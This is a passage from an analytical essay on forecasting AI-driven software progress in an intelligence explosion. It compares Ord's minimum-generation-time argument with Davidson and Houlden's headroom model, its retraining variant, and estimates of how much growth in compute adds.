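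Progress may stop below the ceiling in a headroom estimate, at one of the lower ceilings that Ord lists, such as one set by gaps in the training data. Two intelligence explosions could therefore end at quite different levels, and neither would necessarily produce a system that reasons perfectly.

Ord's theorem is consistent with Davidson and Houlden's results, because their ceiling already prevents infinite growth. A minimum generation time matters for their forecast only if it is long enough to limit the progress made in a year. For example, we could take runs with an r of 2.4, the median initial speed-up and the median parallel-labour exponent, and limit software to one doubling a week, a figure chosen only for illustration. This limit stands in for a minimum generation time with a fixed proportional gain per round.

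| Headroom (OOMs) | First-year progress, no minimum | First-year progress, one doubling a week at most |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6.8 years | 5.7 years |
| 10.5 | 9.9 years | 6.3 years |
| 14 | 13.0 years | 6.3 years |

If each doubling of software takes at least a week, a year allows at most 52 doublings, or 6.5 years of progress. Under this limit, raising the headroom from 10.5 to 14 OOMs adds nothing to the first year's progress, although software would keep improving in the second. Making ten years of progress in one year requires 80 doublings, which is impossible if every doubling takes more than about four and a half days.

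A new model can contain many doublings' worth of improvements, so the length of a training run doesn't give this minimum directly. With one new model a month, fitting ten years of progress into one year would require each model to gain about 0.8 OOMs of effective compute over the last. That would be a large step, but a one-month generation time doesn't rule it out by itself. A forecaster would also need to know how much researchers can improve a system before they have to train it again. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and reinforcement learning.

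### Why the retraining variant gives a different answer

Davidson and Houlden account for training time in their retraining variant, where the company spends some of its software gains on speeding up training in step with progress. Although retraining is an additional obstacle, including it seems to have made large explosions slightly more likely. The chance of ten years of progress in one year was 19% with retraining and 17% without it. The chance of ten years of progress in four months was 14% with retraining and 12% without, and the chance of three years in one was 57% with and 56% without.

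Sampling error could explain differences this small, but the variant also has a feature that favours large explosions. When progress slows, the company can return to longer training runs and use its software gains for capability instead of speed. The formula applies the same correction whether progress is speeding up or slowing down, so a doubling can never take more than twice as long as the one before it. In the main model, the last doubling before the ceiling can take more than a thousand times as long as the previous one. The variant therefore weakens the slowdown near the ceiling, which makes a large explosion more likely in model runs with only slightly more than ten years of headroom.

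It differs from Ord's account mainly in having no minimum training time. The company can always use one more software doubling to halve training time again, whereas Ord expects that at some point no amount of better software will make a round shorter. In a run with an r of 2.4 and 11 OOMs of headroom, software progress peaks at about 34 times its initial pace. If training took three months at the start, it would take less than three days at the peak, when software would double every eight hours or so.

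In the variant, a gradual penalty for faster training hardly affects the forecast, but the variant doesn't test a hard minimum on the doubling time. Adding one would take one extra line of code, though nobody has good data for choosing its value.

### Growth in compute works the other way

In the discussion of Davidson and Houlden's paper, a reader asked for at least a rough estimate of what continued growth in compute would add, given how much compute contributes to progress in the model, and Davidson gave two estimates.

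His conservative estimate continues the present trend. Growing compute has supplied about half of recent progress, so it would add half a year of progress per year, raising the total from four years of progress to four and a half. His more aggressive estimate also counts the effect of extra compute on software research, and comes to about one extra year of progress. He estimated that three times as much compute might make the slow final part of an explosion go two to three times faster.

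The reader objected that, after full automation, progress should be roughly proportional to compute, so ten times the compute would make everything about eight times faster, not just add half a year. Davidson agreed about the speed and said that ten years of progress might take six months instead of twelve. But he said progress would slow so much once r fell below 1 that there might still be only about eleven years of progress in the full year.

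He suggested testing this by doubling the initial speed-up, which has a similar effect to doubling compute on the first day. In the median run with 11 OOMs of headroom, this raises first-year progress from 4.4 to about 5.9 years, somewhat more than his aggressive estimate. The test overstates the effect of doubling compute, because a real company would add its chips over the year.

Faster progress also makes headroom more important. At the usual speed-up, raising the headroom from 7 to 14 OOMs adds 1.3 years of progress to the first year of a median run. Doubling the speed-up increases that gain to about 2.3 years, because software advances further and the 7-OOM ceiling slows it more. If compute for experiments is the bottleneck, more chips would also raise the maximum pace.

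Growing compute could even make headroom matter when r is below 1. With fixed chips, such a run slows down long before the ceiling. If the company keeps adding compute for experiments at a steady rate, and labour and compute have equal weight, the growth equation implies that software improves at a steady rate too:

```
software doublings per doubling of compute = r / (1 − r)
```

At an r of 0.5, each doubling of compute brings one doubling of software, the figure Davidson used for his aggressive estimate, while at an r of 0.8 it brings four. Software would keep improving towards its ceiling as long as compute kept growing, with r falling as it did. A run that gained only a year or two of progress from software alone could therefore eventually use several orders of magnitude of headroom.

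The same feedback operates more weakly while people still do part of the research. Davidson and Houlden's gradual-boost variant assumes that AI was adding 10% to the pace of software progress in 2025, when they wrote it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a newer paper by two METR researchers and seven other economists, uses a series of simple models to examine how AI may speed up AI research (METR 2026). METR wants to know whether capabilities, which have grown rapidly for five years, will start to grow even faster. That growth has come from chips as well as software, and the ceiling in a headroom estimate applies only to software. A company that had exhausted every possible software improvement could still increase its effective compute by buying more chips.
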